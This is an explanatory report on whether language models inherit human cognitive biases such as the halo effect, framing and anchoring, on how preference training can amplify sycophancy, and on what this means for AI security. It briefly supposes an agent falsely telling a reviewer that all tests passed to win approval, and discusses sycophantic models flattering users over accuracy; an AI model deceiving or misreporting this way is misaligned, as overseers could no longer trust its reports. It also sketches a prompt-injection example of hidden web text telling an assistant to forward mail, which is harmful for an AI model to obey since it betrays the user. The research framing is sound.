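# Whether AI systems inherit human biases and exploit human shortcuts, and what this means for securing them

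## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and ratings that people produced. Some researchers and security practitioners conclude that the models also pick up people's typical errors of judgement, and that attackers can exploit those errors much as a con artist exploits a victim's. A related claim is that AI systems exploit the tendency of people who work with them to take the easy option, such as approving a request without reading it. Both claims matter for security because companies now let models check code, handle mail and run commands on their computers.

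A study of code checking illustrates the first claim. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether pieces of program code were safe or vulnerable, meaning open to attack. A sentence before the code described its author as either the team's principal security engineer, who had previously worked at Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, or a newly hired junior developer who had just graduated. The code stayed the same. In the paper's opening example, the model passes a flawed program when told that the senior engineer wrote it and flags the same program when told that the junior developer did. Some models in the study leaned the other way.

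An author's job title doesn't affect whether a program has a security hole, so it shouldn't change a model's verdict on the code. A human reviewer might also be swayed by the title. Psychologists call this the halo effect, which means letting a good impression of a person influence the judgement of something else, such as that person's code. A changed verdict doesn't by itself show that the model learned this bias from people, or that an attacker need only pose as a senior engineer to get unsafe code approved, though both may be true.

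### Shortcuts, biases and prejudice

A shortcut, or heuristic, is a quick rule for judging or choosing that saves effort and usually works. One such rule is to trust experts. Most people take a doctor's word without reading the clinical trials, and they usually do well by it. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls such rules adaptive because they make complex choices manageable, but says they can also lead to cognitive biases.

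A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement, often caused by a mental shortcut. "Systematic" means that the errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, a reviewer has a bias if she misses flaws mainly in the work of people she admires, rather than at random because she is tired.

Besides the halo effect, two biases come up often in work on AI. The framing effect is a change in judgement caused by how the same facts are presented. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) gives the example of preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate", though the odds are the same. Anchoring is the tendency of a judgement to move towards an earlier number or verdict. A seller's high asking price raises the buyer's own estimate, and a note that a program passed yesterday's scan can make today's reviewer more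 likely to approve it.

In public debate about AI, "bias" more often means prejudice about social groups, as when a hiring system marks down women. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish "systemic bias", meaning institutional practices that favour some groups over others, from "human bias", meaning errors of thought such as anchoring, and "statistical bias", meaning distortions that arise when a sample does not represent the population. In *The drive to simulate human behaviour in AI agents*, published by the telecoms company Orange, Orange researcher Moustafa Zouinar says that models may reflect both cognitive and social biases because people produced the training data. Prejudice matters for security when it changes a security judgement, for instance if a code checker were more lenient with authors whose names suggested one nationality.

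### What inheritance would require

The claim that models inherit human biases has weak and strong versions. A guide from USC Libraries, at the University of Southern California, gives a weak version, in which models do not think as people do but reproduce some human patterns because people wrote their training text and then tuned them further. *The Silicon Psyche* (Canale and Thimmaraju, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that models have inherited human "psychological architecture", including the weaknesses that con artists exploit, and that security testers who look only for technical attacks will miss these weaknesses. *AI & Humans*, on the security blog Schneier on Security, emphasizes human feedback during training and suggests that the likeness "may be more nurture than nature". An earlier paper, *Training data and rationality* (2019), raised the same concern about defensive software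 that learns from historical security data, since such data reflect the irrational choices of the people behind them.

These versions differ on when the inheritance happens, and training has several stages at which it could.

- Pretraining comes first. The model learns to predict text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. If that collection held many reviews that go easy on famous programmers, a model that predicted such reviews well would go easy on them too.
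- Instruction tuning is further training on example requests and good answers, such as a question about a contract followed by a clear summary. People often write the answers.
- Preference training rewards the answers that human raters prefer. A rater sees two replies to the same question and picks one, and training makes replies like the winner more likely. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

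Some parts of this process don't come from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes training that rewards a model for provably correct mathematics or working code, and a growing use of synthetic data, which computer programs generate. A model's errors could also come from this training or data.

The inheritance claim therefore joins three statements, and each needs its own evidence.

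**The model errs as people do.** A changed verdict is not enough to show this, because the change might be sensible. Shahriar and colleagues concede that a junior's authorship may justify a closer look at the code. Two measures help distinguish a sensible change from bias. The detection rate is the share of flawed programs that the checker flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags. A checker that examined the junior's work more closely should find more real flaws without raising many more false alarms. If both rates rise together, the checker has only become more likely to flag any program. The error must also be in the same direction as the human one. A model that flagged code more often because a senior engineer wrote it would also be biased, but not in the same way as a reviewer who trusts senior engineers too much.

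**It does so because of human data.** Two systems can make the same mistake for different reasons. If experienced engineers really do leave fewer flaws in their code, a model could learn from accurate records, with no human opinion in them, that senior authors' code tends to be safer. It could then rely on that pattern even when a flaw is plainly visible. This would look exactly like a human halo effect from the outside, but the model would not have inherited it from human bias.

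**Someone can use the error.** An attacker needs control over the cue, which in the code-checking case means being able to attach a false job title to a program. The attacker also needs some idea of which way the model leans, and something to gain when it errs. None of this involves giving the model an order. In that respect it differs from prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material that a model reads, to make it do what its user did not ask. An example is a web page with hidden text telling an assistant to forward the user's mail. (Some regard prompt injection itself as social engineering of a machine.)

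A model can be exploitable even if it doesn't inherit human biases. A quirk with no human counterpart, such as an odd string of characters that disrupts the model's output, is as useful to an attacker as an inherited bias.

Defenders need to know whether models' weaknesses come from human ones. If they do, decades of research on people already suggest what to test, and remedies that help people may also help models. Canale and Thimmaraju assume this when they adapt a catalogue of 100 indicators of human vulnerability to test models and propose "psychological firewalls" to protect them. If models share only some human weaknesses, testers who use the catalogue will look for weaknesses that a model lacks and miss those that only models have.

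### What "exploiting human shortcuts" can mean

The companion claim starts from convenience-seeking, the preference for whatever takes the least effort now. People reuse one password because many are hard to remember, so a thief who steals it from a small shop can also open the victim's email. An office worker clicks "Allow" on the twentieth permission request because the first nineteen were harmless. A programmer pastes in code from a chatbot, sees that it runs and moves on, although code that runs can still have a security flaw. These choices are understandable, because being careful always takes effort now, while the harm is rare and comes later, if at all.

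Automation bias is over-reliance on the output of an automated aid, and it often occurs when accepting the machine's suggestion is the easy option. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. For example, a reviewer might delete sound code because a scanner called it dangerous, or might miss a flaw after they stop reading because the scanner flagged nothing. According to *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026), the danger is greatest when the person is short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Automation bias can weaken the common safeguard of a "human in the loop", a person who must approve each action before the system carries it out, because the safeguard does little if that person approves without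 reading. The bias may not be confined to people, as *Trusting the Tool* also applies the idea to language models that rely on a scanner's report.

To say that AI systems "exploit" such habits can mean three quite different things.

**Training favours answers that appeal to hurried raters.** Suppose a rater has two minutes to compare two answers, but checking either properly would take twenty. The rater will tend to choose the confident, tidy, agreeable answer, and preference training will make the model produce more like it. This can happen without anyone planning it and without the model having any aim concerning people. One likely result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. For example, a developer writes that he has already checked his login code and it looks fine, and the model agrees although the code has a flaw.

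Exploiting a bias is different from inheriting it, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve a rater and a model. If a rater favors confident answers, training on his ratings may produce a model that sounds confident but is not itself swayed by confident answers. A test for one trait could easily miss the other.

**An agent manipulates people as a means to its task.** An agent is a model that takes actions with tools, such as browsing, sending mail or running code. Suppose a company tells an agent to get a software change approved by the evening. The agent might tell the reviewer that the matter is urgent and that all tests have passed, when they have not. Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness. They count rational argument as persuasion too, so an agent that asked for approval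 and gave honest reasons would be persuading without manipulating.

Practitioners often use these words more loosely. Dan Lahav of the security company Irregular describes a simulation in *Securing the AI Frontier*, a podcast from Sequoia Capital, one of his investors. In the simulation, one model stopped work and convinced another that they should both take a break. Lahav calls this social engineering, but the target was a model rather than a person, and his account includes no deception. He also does not name the models.

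**Human attackers use AI to manipulate people.** Social engineering means getting someone to break a security rule by deceiving or pressing them. Its most familiar form is phishing, in which a fake message asks for a password or a payment. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) divides a social engineering attack into investigating the target, planning, making contact and carrying it out, and argues that language models can automate work at every stage. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI-written phishing, finds that such messages use old persuasion principles, including authority and scarcity. A message that seems to come from the finance director and wants the money by five o'clock relies on both. A legitimate business can also exploit convenience by design, using dark patterns, which are interfaces that lead users into choices they did not intend. For example, an interface might have a large bright button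 for "Approve all" and a small grey link for "Review".

The remedies have little in common. Reducing sycophancy means changing how raters judge responses and what training rewards. A manipulative agent should be limited in what it may do and whom it may contact. Phishing's intended victims need protection whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Only training experiments test the cause directly. Itzhak and colleagues took two pretrained models and two sets of instruction data and tuned each model on each set, which gives four combinations. They also repeated the tuning with different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the examples, to measure how much of a bias is due to chance. If the pattern of biases follows the instruction data, the tuning is the likely source, and if it follows the pretrained model, pretraining is more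 likely. Even a clear result identifies only the stage of training, not what in that stage caused the biases, because two pretrained models can differ in their design as well as in their text. A more direct test would pretrain the same model on different collections of text, which Itzhak and colleagues dismiss as costly and unrealistic.

Psychological tests, in which researchers give a model puzzles that people often get wrong, can show whether the model makes the same mistakes as people. They cannot show why it makes them. The model may also be repeating memorized answers, because the classic puzzles and the usual human responses appear in many textbooks.

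Security experiments on models add a realistic task and a measurable loss, such as a flaw that the checker lets through. They can show that a cue changes a model's verdict and that an attack works under the experimenters' conditions. Whether a real attacker could plant the same cue depends on how a company has set up its systems.

Testing the companion claim requires human subjects. In a controlled experiment, researchers can give one group AI output and another group something else, then compare what each group believes, approves or misses. But participants usually know they are in a study, and they have less to lose than an employee with access to the payroll.

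Measurements of deployed systems can show how often something happens in real use, but they are poor evidence of motives. For example, if a log shows an approval after one second, the user may have been careless or may have already known the answer. Incident reports show that something has happened at least once outside a laboratory. They don't give a rate, because many incidents never come to light and the companies involved often decide what to publish.

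Testing a defence can provide indirect evidence of what causes a failure. If hiding the author's name from a code checker makes its verdicts consistent, the name was probably causing them to vary. The test does not show how the model became sensitive to names, and a defence that holds against a fixed set of attacks may still fail against an attacker who has studied it.

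## How training could pass human biases to a model

Human errors could reach a model through the text it learns to predict or through the ratings that shape its answers. Errors can pass through text from the start of pretraining, and ordinary human writing is enough to carry them. They pass through ratings only if raters share a weakness and the training method acts on it. Researchers used to attribute sycophancy mostly to ratings, but experiments since 2025 point more towards earlier stages of training.

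### Predicting human text

In pretraining, a model assigns a probability to each possible next word in a passage. Training adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in the text.

A model could pick up a bias by learning to predict biased judgments. Suppose half of the code reviews in the training text are of famous engineers' code and half are of unknown engineers' code, and both groups' code has flaws equally often. The reviewers approved 90% of the famous engineers' code and 60% of the unknown engineers' code. A model that ignored the author would do best to predict a 75% chance of approval for every review, for an average loss of 0.56. A model that used the author's name would predict 90% and 60%, which would lower its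 average loss to 0.50. Training therefore favours using the name, whether or not the reviewers were right.

Training could also pass on any other habit of human writers that helps a model predict text. One is deference to experts, since a professor's claim usually meets less argument than the same claim from a stranger. Another is consistency with earlier commitments. Someone who writes in the first paragraph of a report that a program is safe rarely concludes in the fourth that it isn't, so a model that has written such a first paragraph will tend to keep to that conclusion, even if a flaw turns up in the third.

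Learning from human text can give a model the ability to reproduce human biases, but doesn't guarantee that the model will show them. Human text also includes security guides that tell reviewers to ignore who wrote the code, and textbooks that warn against the halo effect. To predict text well, a model must be able to continue a review as carefully or carelessly as it began. When a company asks the model to check code, how carefully it does so depends on what the request resembles and on later training.

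### Rewarding what raters prefer

Preference training usually begins by turning ratings into numbers. Raters compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r, so that the scores account for the raters' choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%.

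Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from its earlier behaviour. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the ideal outcome of that compromise:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

In this formula, π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before preference training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and β is the strength of the penalty. The method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

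Suppose raters give an answer 1 point for being correct, rate its tone from 0 to 3 for confidence, and add half that rating to the score. A wrong answer in the most confident tone scores 1.5, and a correct answer in a plain tone scores 1. With a lead of 0.5, the wrong answer wins 62% of comparisons. This bias is fairly mild, but at β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the wrong answer against the correct one by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. If the model gave the wrong answer once for every 100 correct ones before training, it would give it about 148 times for every 100 afterward, or 60% of the time. At β = 1, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.65.

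Whether training amplifies or suppresses the wrong answer depends on how much the raters care about tone. If they gave tone a weight below one third, the correct answer would score higher and the same training would suppress the wrong one. In this idealized picture, ratings can amplify a tendency but can't create one, because the formula multiplies the probability the model already gives each answer, and an answer it would never have given stays at zero.

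Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for agreement with a user's false belief. Training increases agreement if, among the answers the original model would give, those that agree tend to get higher rewards. The effect nearly vanishes when the original model is already almost certain how to answer, because it then gives hardly any answers of the other kind for training to promote. Even if raters favour agreement in most comparisons, the resulting reward may not favour it, because a few heavy losses for agreement can outweigh many narrow wins. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) extends the argument to biases that depend on the rater's state at the time.

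Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, and publicly available reward models scored them all. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers had another model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimization, so they indicate the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

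Over-rewarding agreement affects security more directly than over-rewarding confidence, because a model that has learned to agree with users' claims also agrees with an attacker's.

### What raters actually reward

Much of the case against ratings comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sharma, Tong and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from human ratings that the AI company Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, although raters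 also rewarded truthfulness.

Optimizing answers for such ratings had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues measured three kinds. Two became less common when they used the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 to pick the best of up to 32 answers, but two became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Repeating a user's mistake without correcting it fell with the first method and rose with the second. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, and the researchers conclude only that ratings are likely part of the cause.

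The 2023 analysis of ratings did not separate agreeing with a user who is right, which isn't a fault, from agreeing with one who is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated the two for three sets of human ratings. In Anthropic's set, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries. The researchers conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often largest where agreement is appropriate.

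Their own breakdown is less reassuring about Chatbot Arena, where the largest gap, 23.4 points, was for moral and interpersonal claims that the automated grader had judged invalid. That is close to the 24-point gap in the worked example (62% against 38%), although the measures differ slightly because real ratings include ties. For the same kind of claim, the Community Alignment raters leaned 2.3 points against agreement. The results depend a lot on who does the rating and what they think their job is.

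Ratings can also come from an automated judge. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on such ratings. Scoring instructions that emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that played them down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values moved the results in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that badly chosen scoring instructions can make a model more sycophantic even without human raters.

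### When sycophancy appears

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested whether sycophancy rises sharply during preference training, as it should if ratings were its main source. The study used SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three small models whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. On three tests of sycophancy, the instruction-tuned copies already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained copies. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

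The training stage that affected sycophancy most varied by test. When users asked for personal advice, OLMo 3's sycophancy rose from 53% after pretraining to 84% after instruction tuning, then only to 88% after preference training. When users disputed a correct answer, the pretrained versions gave in more than the instruction-tuned ones in all three model families. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, in a final stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers rather than answers that raters liked.

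Human raters may still be partly responsible. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the instruction data came from leading commercial models that had already gone through preference training. A preference for agreement could pass from raters to a commercial model, then into the answers it writes, and then to a smaller model during instruction tuning. The smaller model would then appear sycophantic before any rater had judged its answers.

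### Which stage sets the cognitive biases

Unlike sycophancy, most of the biases that psychologists study have little to do with pleasing a user. Early evidence linked these biases to instruction tuning. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their tuned versions on adapted psychology experiments. One tested the certainty effect, the preference for a sure payment over a gamble that is worth more on average, such as $3,000 for certain over an 80% chance of $4,000. Another tested belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than by its logic.

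The table gives their scores. The row for the model OLMo comes from Itzhak and colleagues' later experiment. A score of 0 means no bias, a positive score means an error in the direction humans err, and a negative score means an error in the opposite direction. Arrows run from the pretrained model to the tuned one. GPT-3 has two tuned versions, and the second also went through RLHF.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
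|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.21 | 0.04 → 0.55 → 0.65 |
| T5 | 0.09 → 0.17 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.03 → 0.39 |
| Mistral | 0.03 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| OLMo | 0.00 → −0.13 | 0.04 → −0.32 | 0.00 → 0.53 |

The first three rows look like strong evidence that tuning introduces human-like bias, but the rise in T5's certainty effect was not statistically significant, and OpenAI may have changed more than the tuning between GPT-3 versions. But according to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), Hagendorff and colleagues reported in other early work that intuitive errors in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. In the OLMo row, tuning also pushed two of the three scores away from the human direction.

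A rise in bias after tuning doesn't show that the tuning data contained the bias, because tuning might only bring out a bias the model already had from pretraining. To separate these possibilities, Itzhak and colleagues swapped instruction data between two models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, in a 2025 experiment. They chose these models because the tuned versions leaned in opposite directions on some biases. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and an assistant. The other, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks, and the researchers cut it from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match Tulu-2. They tuned each model on each dataset with three random seeds, producing twelve tuned models, and tested them on 32 biases, including framing, anchoring and loss aversion.

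The seeds had a moderate effect on bias scores, which varied slightly more from seed to seed than scores on a test of general knowledge did. Bias scores averaged over three seeds correlated with those of the original tuned models at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. A single bias score from a single training run is therefore weak evidence about a model.

The researchers checked whether the tuned models' lists of bias scores grouped better by pretrained model or by instruction data. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when groups are tight and well separated. It was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. On the certainty effect and on belief bias for valid arguments, most OLMo-based models scored negative and most T5-based models scored positive, whichever instruction data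 they were tuned on.

The experiment tuned the models with LoRA, which saves computation by training a small number of added weights instead of the whole model. To check that LoRA hadn't produced the result, Itzhak and colleagues also tested versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B that other developers had fully tuned on Tulu-2 or on ShareGPT, another set of conversations. These models also grouped by pretrained model. Llama2 and Mistral are much closer to each other in design than OLMo and T5 are, so the pattern doesn't require a large difference in design.

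The comparison favours pretraining quite clearly, but the groups are loose. The silhouette score of 0.104 is low on a scale that goes up to 1, and models with the same pretraining were only about 11% closer to each other than to the rest. "Mainly shaped by pretraining" is a fair description if the alternative is instruction data, but these results don't show that pretraining determines a model's biases in detail.

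The 2023 and 2025 results are compatible if pretraining largely sets the direction of a bias and tuning affects how strongly it shows. A 2023 result supports this reading. When Itzhak and colleagues gave the pretrained Mistral a few unrelated sample questions with answers to show it the format, its certainty-effect score rose from 0.03 to 0.31 without any tuning. But the other pretrained models' scores stayed low, so this explanation is incomplete.

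Neither result shows that the bias came from human errors in the text. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, cites the 2025 experiment for the claim that models inherit biases from pretraining data in which human language reflects cognitive errors. The experiment doesn't show this, because its pretrained models differed in design as well as text. The claim also fits OLMo poorly, since OLMo learned from human text but, after tuning, made two of the three errors in the table in the opposite direction.

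The models are also small and old, and the swap involved only instruction tuning, not preference training. Current commercial models go through far more training after pretraining, which could weaken the pretrained model's influence.

### Explanations that need no human error

Some results that look like inherited bias have simpler explanations, and these predict different weaknesses.

A model may have memorized a test for bias, including the answer that most people give. Itzhak and colleagues guarded against word-for-word recall by writing new versions of the experiments with different products, prices and wordings. They still suggest that similar questions and answers in the tuning data may cause the biases. A memorized answer would be of little use to an attacker, because it wouldn't carry over to unfamiliar code.

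A test could also easily report a bias when the model merely favours a common phrase. After the word "Answer:", a pretrained model may give "Option 2" a higher probability than "Option 1" whatever the options are. Itzhak and colleagues corrected for this in the pretrained models by comparing each answer's probability after the full question with its probability after "Answer:" alone.

Anchoring might come from copying. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) describes induction heads, pairs of model components that continue patterns from earlier in the same text. If "B" followed "A" earlier, they make "B" more likely to follow the next "A". This mechanism could pull a model's estimate towards a number in the prompt without any human-like reasoning about the number. Models presumably learn to copy because human text is full of repetition, so the bias would still come from human data, but not from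 a human error of judgement.

Models also take shortcuts that people rarely would. In the 2023 study, the pretrained GPT-3 almost always chose the last option offered, whatever it was. Flan-T5, the tuned version of T5, nearly always chose the more expensive of two products. When the researchers added a third product that was worse than the expensive one, to make the expensive one look good, the model sometimes chose the third product, which a person would hardly ever do. Order effects can also come from a model's design, according to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, because in many models each word can draw only on the words before it. An attacker could exploit an order effect by controlling what comes last.

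### Looking for the cause directly

Several groups have looked for biases inside models. *CogBias* (2026) treats a bias as a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a pattern of numbers that researchers can add or subtract while the model runs. Adjusting activity along such directions reduced measured bias by 26–32%. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) traces the components that carry an anchor from the prompt to the answer, and finds that these pathways vary with model family and instruction tuning. Results like these are useful for fixing a bias because they show how a model produces it, but they don't show how the model acquired it.

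Yang and colleagues found an internal direction for sycophancy in each of three models, then measured how strongly samples of the training data activated it. Instruction data and preference data scored about the same per example in SmolLM3, instruction data scored higher in Tülu 3, and preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many instruction examples as preference examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets for each model were instruction datasets. Preferred answers also scored higher on average than rejected ones in all three models, as we would expect if the models learned sycophancy from ratings. Yang and colleagues call this evidence suggestive rather than causal, because data that activates a direction may not have created it.

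Pretraining the same model on different text is the more direct test, and it takes less compute with small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes them as a low-compute way to test changes to pretraining data, but it studies social prejudice. It compares a small collection of text with a reconstruction of the much larger one used to train BERT, an older language model. Both collections mention men more than women, and the models trained on them show the same skew. A similar study of the halo effect could train two small models on the same code reviews, with the authors' names left in place for one and shuffled at random for the other, then test whether only the first overrates code attributed to famous engineers.

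## Psychological tests given to models

Psychologists often test people for a bias by asking two groups the same question with one irrelevant detail changed. If the groups' average answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference. Researchers now run the same kind of experiment on language models, usually by giving one model both versions in separate conversations.

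The version without the detail is the control, and the version with it is the treatment. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) contains a large collection of such pairs, which later studies have reused. In one of its anchoring tests, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company deciding what share of a budget to spend promoting a new service on social media. In the control, the model chooses a share between 0% and 100%, in steps of ten. In the treatment, it must first say whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, and then answer the same question.

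A setting called temperature controls how much a model's answers to the same question can vary. Some studies leave the temperature well above zero and ask each version of a question 10 or 100 times. Malberg and colleagues set it to zero, took one answer per version and ran 1,000 different tests for each bias. Asking one question 100 times measures the response to that question precisely, but showing that a bias is general requires many different questions.

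### Turning a shift into a score

Malberg and colleagues convert each pair of answers into a score between −1 and 1. The form they use most is:

score = k · (a_C − a_T) / max(a_C, a_T)

Here a_C is the answer to the control and a_T is the answer to the treatment. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a shift in the direction people err counts as positive.

Suppose a model allocates 40% of the budget in the control and 70% after a question that mentions 90%. With k = −1, the score is (70 − 40)/70, or 0.43. A more general form of the formula measures each answer's distance from a reference value. If the reference is the 90% anchor, the distance falls from 50 points to 20, and the score is (50 − 20)/50, or 0.60.

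*The Long Road to the Same Answer*, which draws on the same collection of tests, divides the shift by the full width of the scale instead. On that measure the same two answers score 0.30. The simple formula also exaggerates shifts at the low end of the scale. It gives 0.50 for a rise from 10% to 20% and 0.11 for a rise from 80% to 90%, whereas the 2026 paper's formula gives 0.10 for both. Comparing the size of scores across studies that use different formulas therefore makes little sense.

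Ignoring the direction of the shift causes a different problem, because a large average can then mean that a model is erratic rather than biased. Malberg and colleagues included a dummy model that picked its answers at random. Its shifts cancelled out, so its average score was close to 0. With the signs removed, its average was 0.54, higher than for any of the 20 real models (0.32 to 0.41).

### Surveys of models from 2023 to 2025

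The full collection covers 30 biases that often come up in management research. Malberg and colleagues wrote five tests per bias in each of 200 business scenarios, for a total of 30,000, and GPT-4o filled in the details. Most average scores were positive. Framing averaged 0.41 and anchoring 0.39, with large differences between models. On anchoring, GPT-4o scored 0.60 and WizardLM-2 7B scored −0.05. More capable models weren't clearly less biased.

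The halo effect averaged 0.34 and was positive in all 20 models. In that test, the model rated one attribute of an asset after reading something good or bad about an unrelated attribute. The effect is similar to source framing, in which a judgement of a statement changes with the person or group named as its author. The same design can test source framing if the control gives the statement without an author and each treatment names a different one. The halo scores make source framing plausible but don't measure it, because the unrelated attribute described the asset, not an author.

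*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gave 45 models 220 scenarios covering eight biases, varied the jobs, objects and numbers in each scenario, and collected about 2.8 million answers. It classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, rather than scoring the shift between two versions of a scenario. In one scenario, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. Choosing the second counts as framing bias, because the first surgeon's success rate is 89%.

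The share of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model. A model that guessed between two options would give the biased answer half the time, so the smallest models may not have processed the questions well enough to show bias. Single answers are also hard to interpret, because a model might choose the second surgeon in response to the word "success" or because it tends to choose whichever option comes second.

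Economists distinguish between biased preferences and biased beliefs. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked 12 models 16 questions from psychology experiments, 100 times each. Six questions concerned preferences, such as attitudes to risk, and ten concerned beliefs, such as estimates of probability.

One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between a sure extra $500 and an even chance of an extra $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure money. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people gamble. Both parts offer the same choice, between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, so it is inconsistent to take the sure option in one and gamble in the other.

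Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions, but mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions. The counts were three and eight for GPT-4, four and eight for Claude 3 Opus, and three and five for Llama 3 70B. Larger and newer models tended to be more human-like on preferences and more rational on beliefs. Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training explains the first trend, and that more data and computing power explain the second, but they didn't test either explanation. The models in this recent paper date from 2023 and 2024.

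These three surveys compare models with a standard of rationality or with published results on people. To show that models are *more* biased than people, researchers have to give both the same questions. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did this in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. According to the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, they gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4, Llama 3, Claude 3 and a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study with 490 people replicated the result. In dilemmas between self-interest and the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people.

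*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports a similar result in medicine. In a study published in *NEJM AI*, the biases in models' clinical recommendations were often larger than those of practising doctors.

A model may have inherited a bias from people even if its bias is stronger than theirs, because copying human judgement can amplify a bias. If 60% of people favour doing nothing, a model that always gives the most common answer will favour it 100% of the time.

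### Whether reasoning helps

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Dual-process theory attributes many biases in human judgement to fast, intuitive thinking that slower deliberation can correct. If models' biases work the same way, reasoning should weaken them.

Results from 2025 gave this idea some support, mostly for framing. In tests by Knipper and colleagues, Qwen2.5-32B gave the biased answer to framing questions 39.8% of the time, while QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model of the same size, did so 18.2% of the time. Anchoring fell much less, from 27.7% to 22.4%. Knipper and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps with framing in particular, although in this pair the tendency to judge people by stereotypes also fell, from 59.9% to 41.3%.

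*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested more directly whether reasoning reduces bias, using seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. It used 30 questions, five for each of six biases, and asked each version ten times. The study compared reasoning models with similar models that did not reason, and varied how much reasoning it allowed. The reasoning models' bias scores were larger in magnitude by an average of 0.031 (95% interval −0.010 to 0.074). The study therefore found no sign that reasoning reduced bias, and no reliable sign that it increased it.

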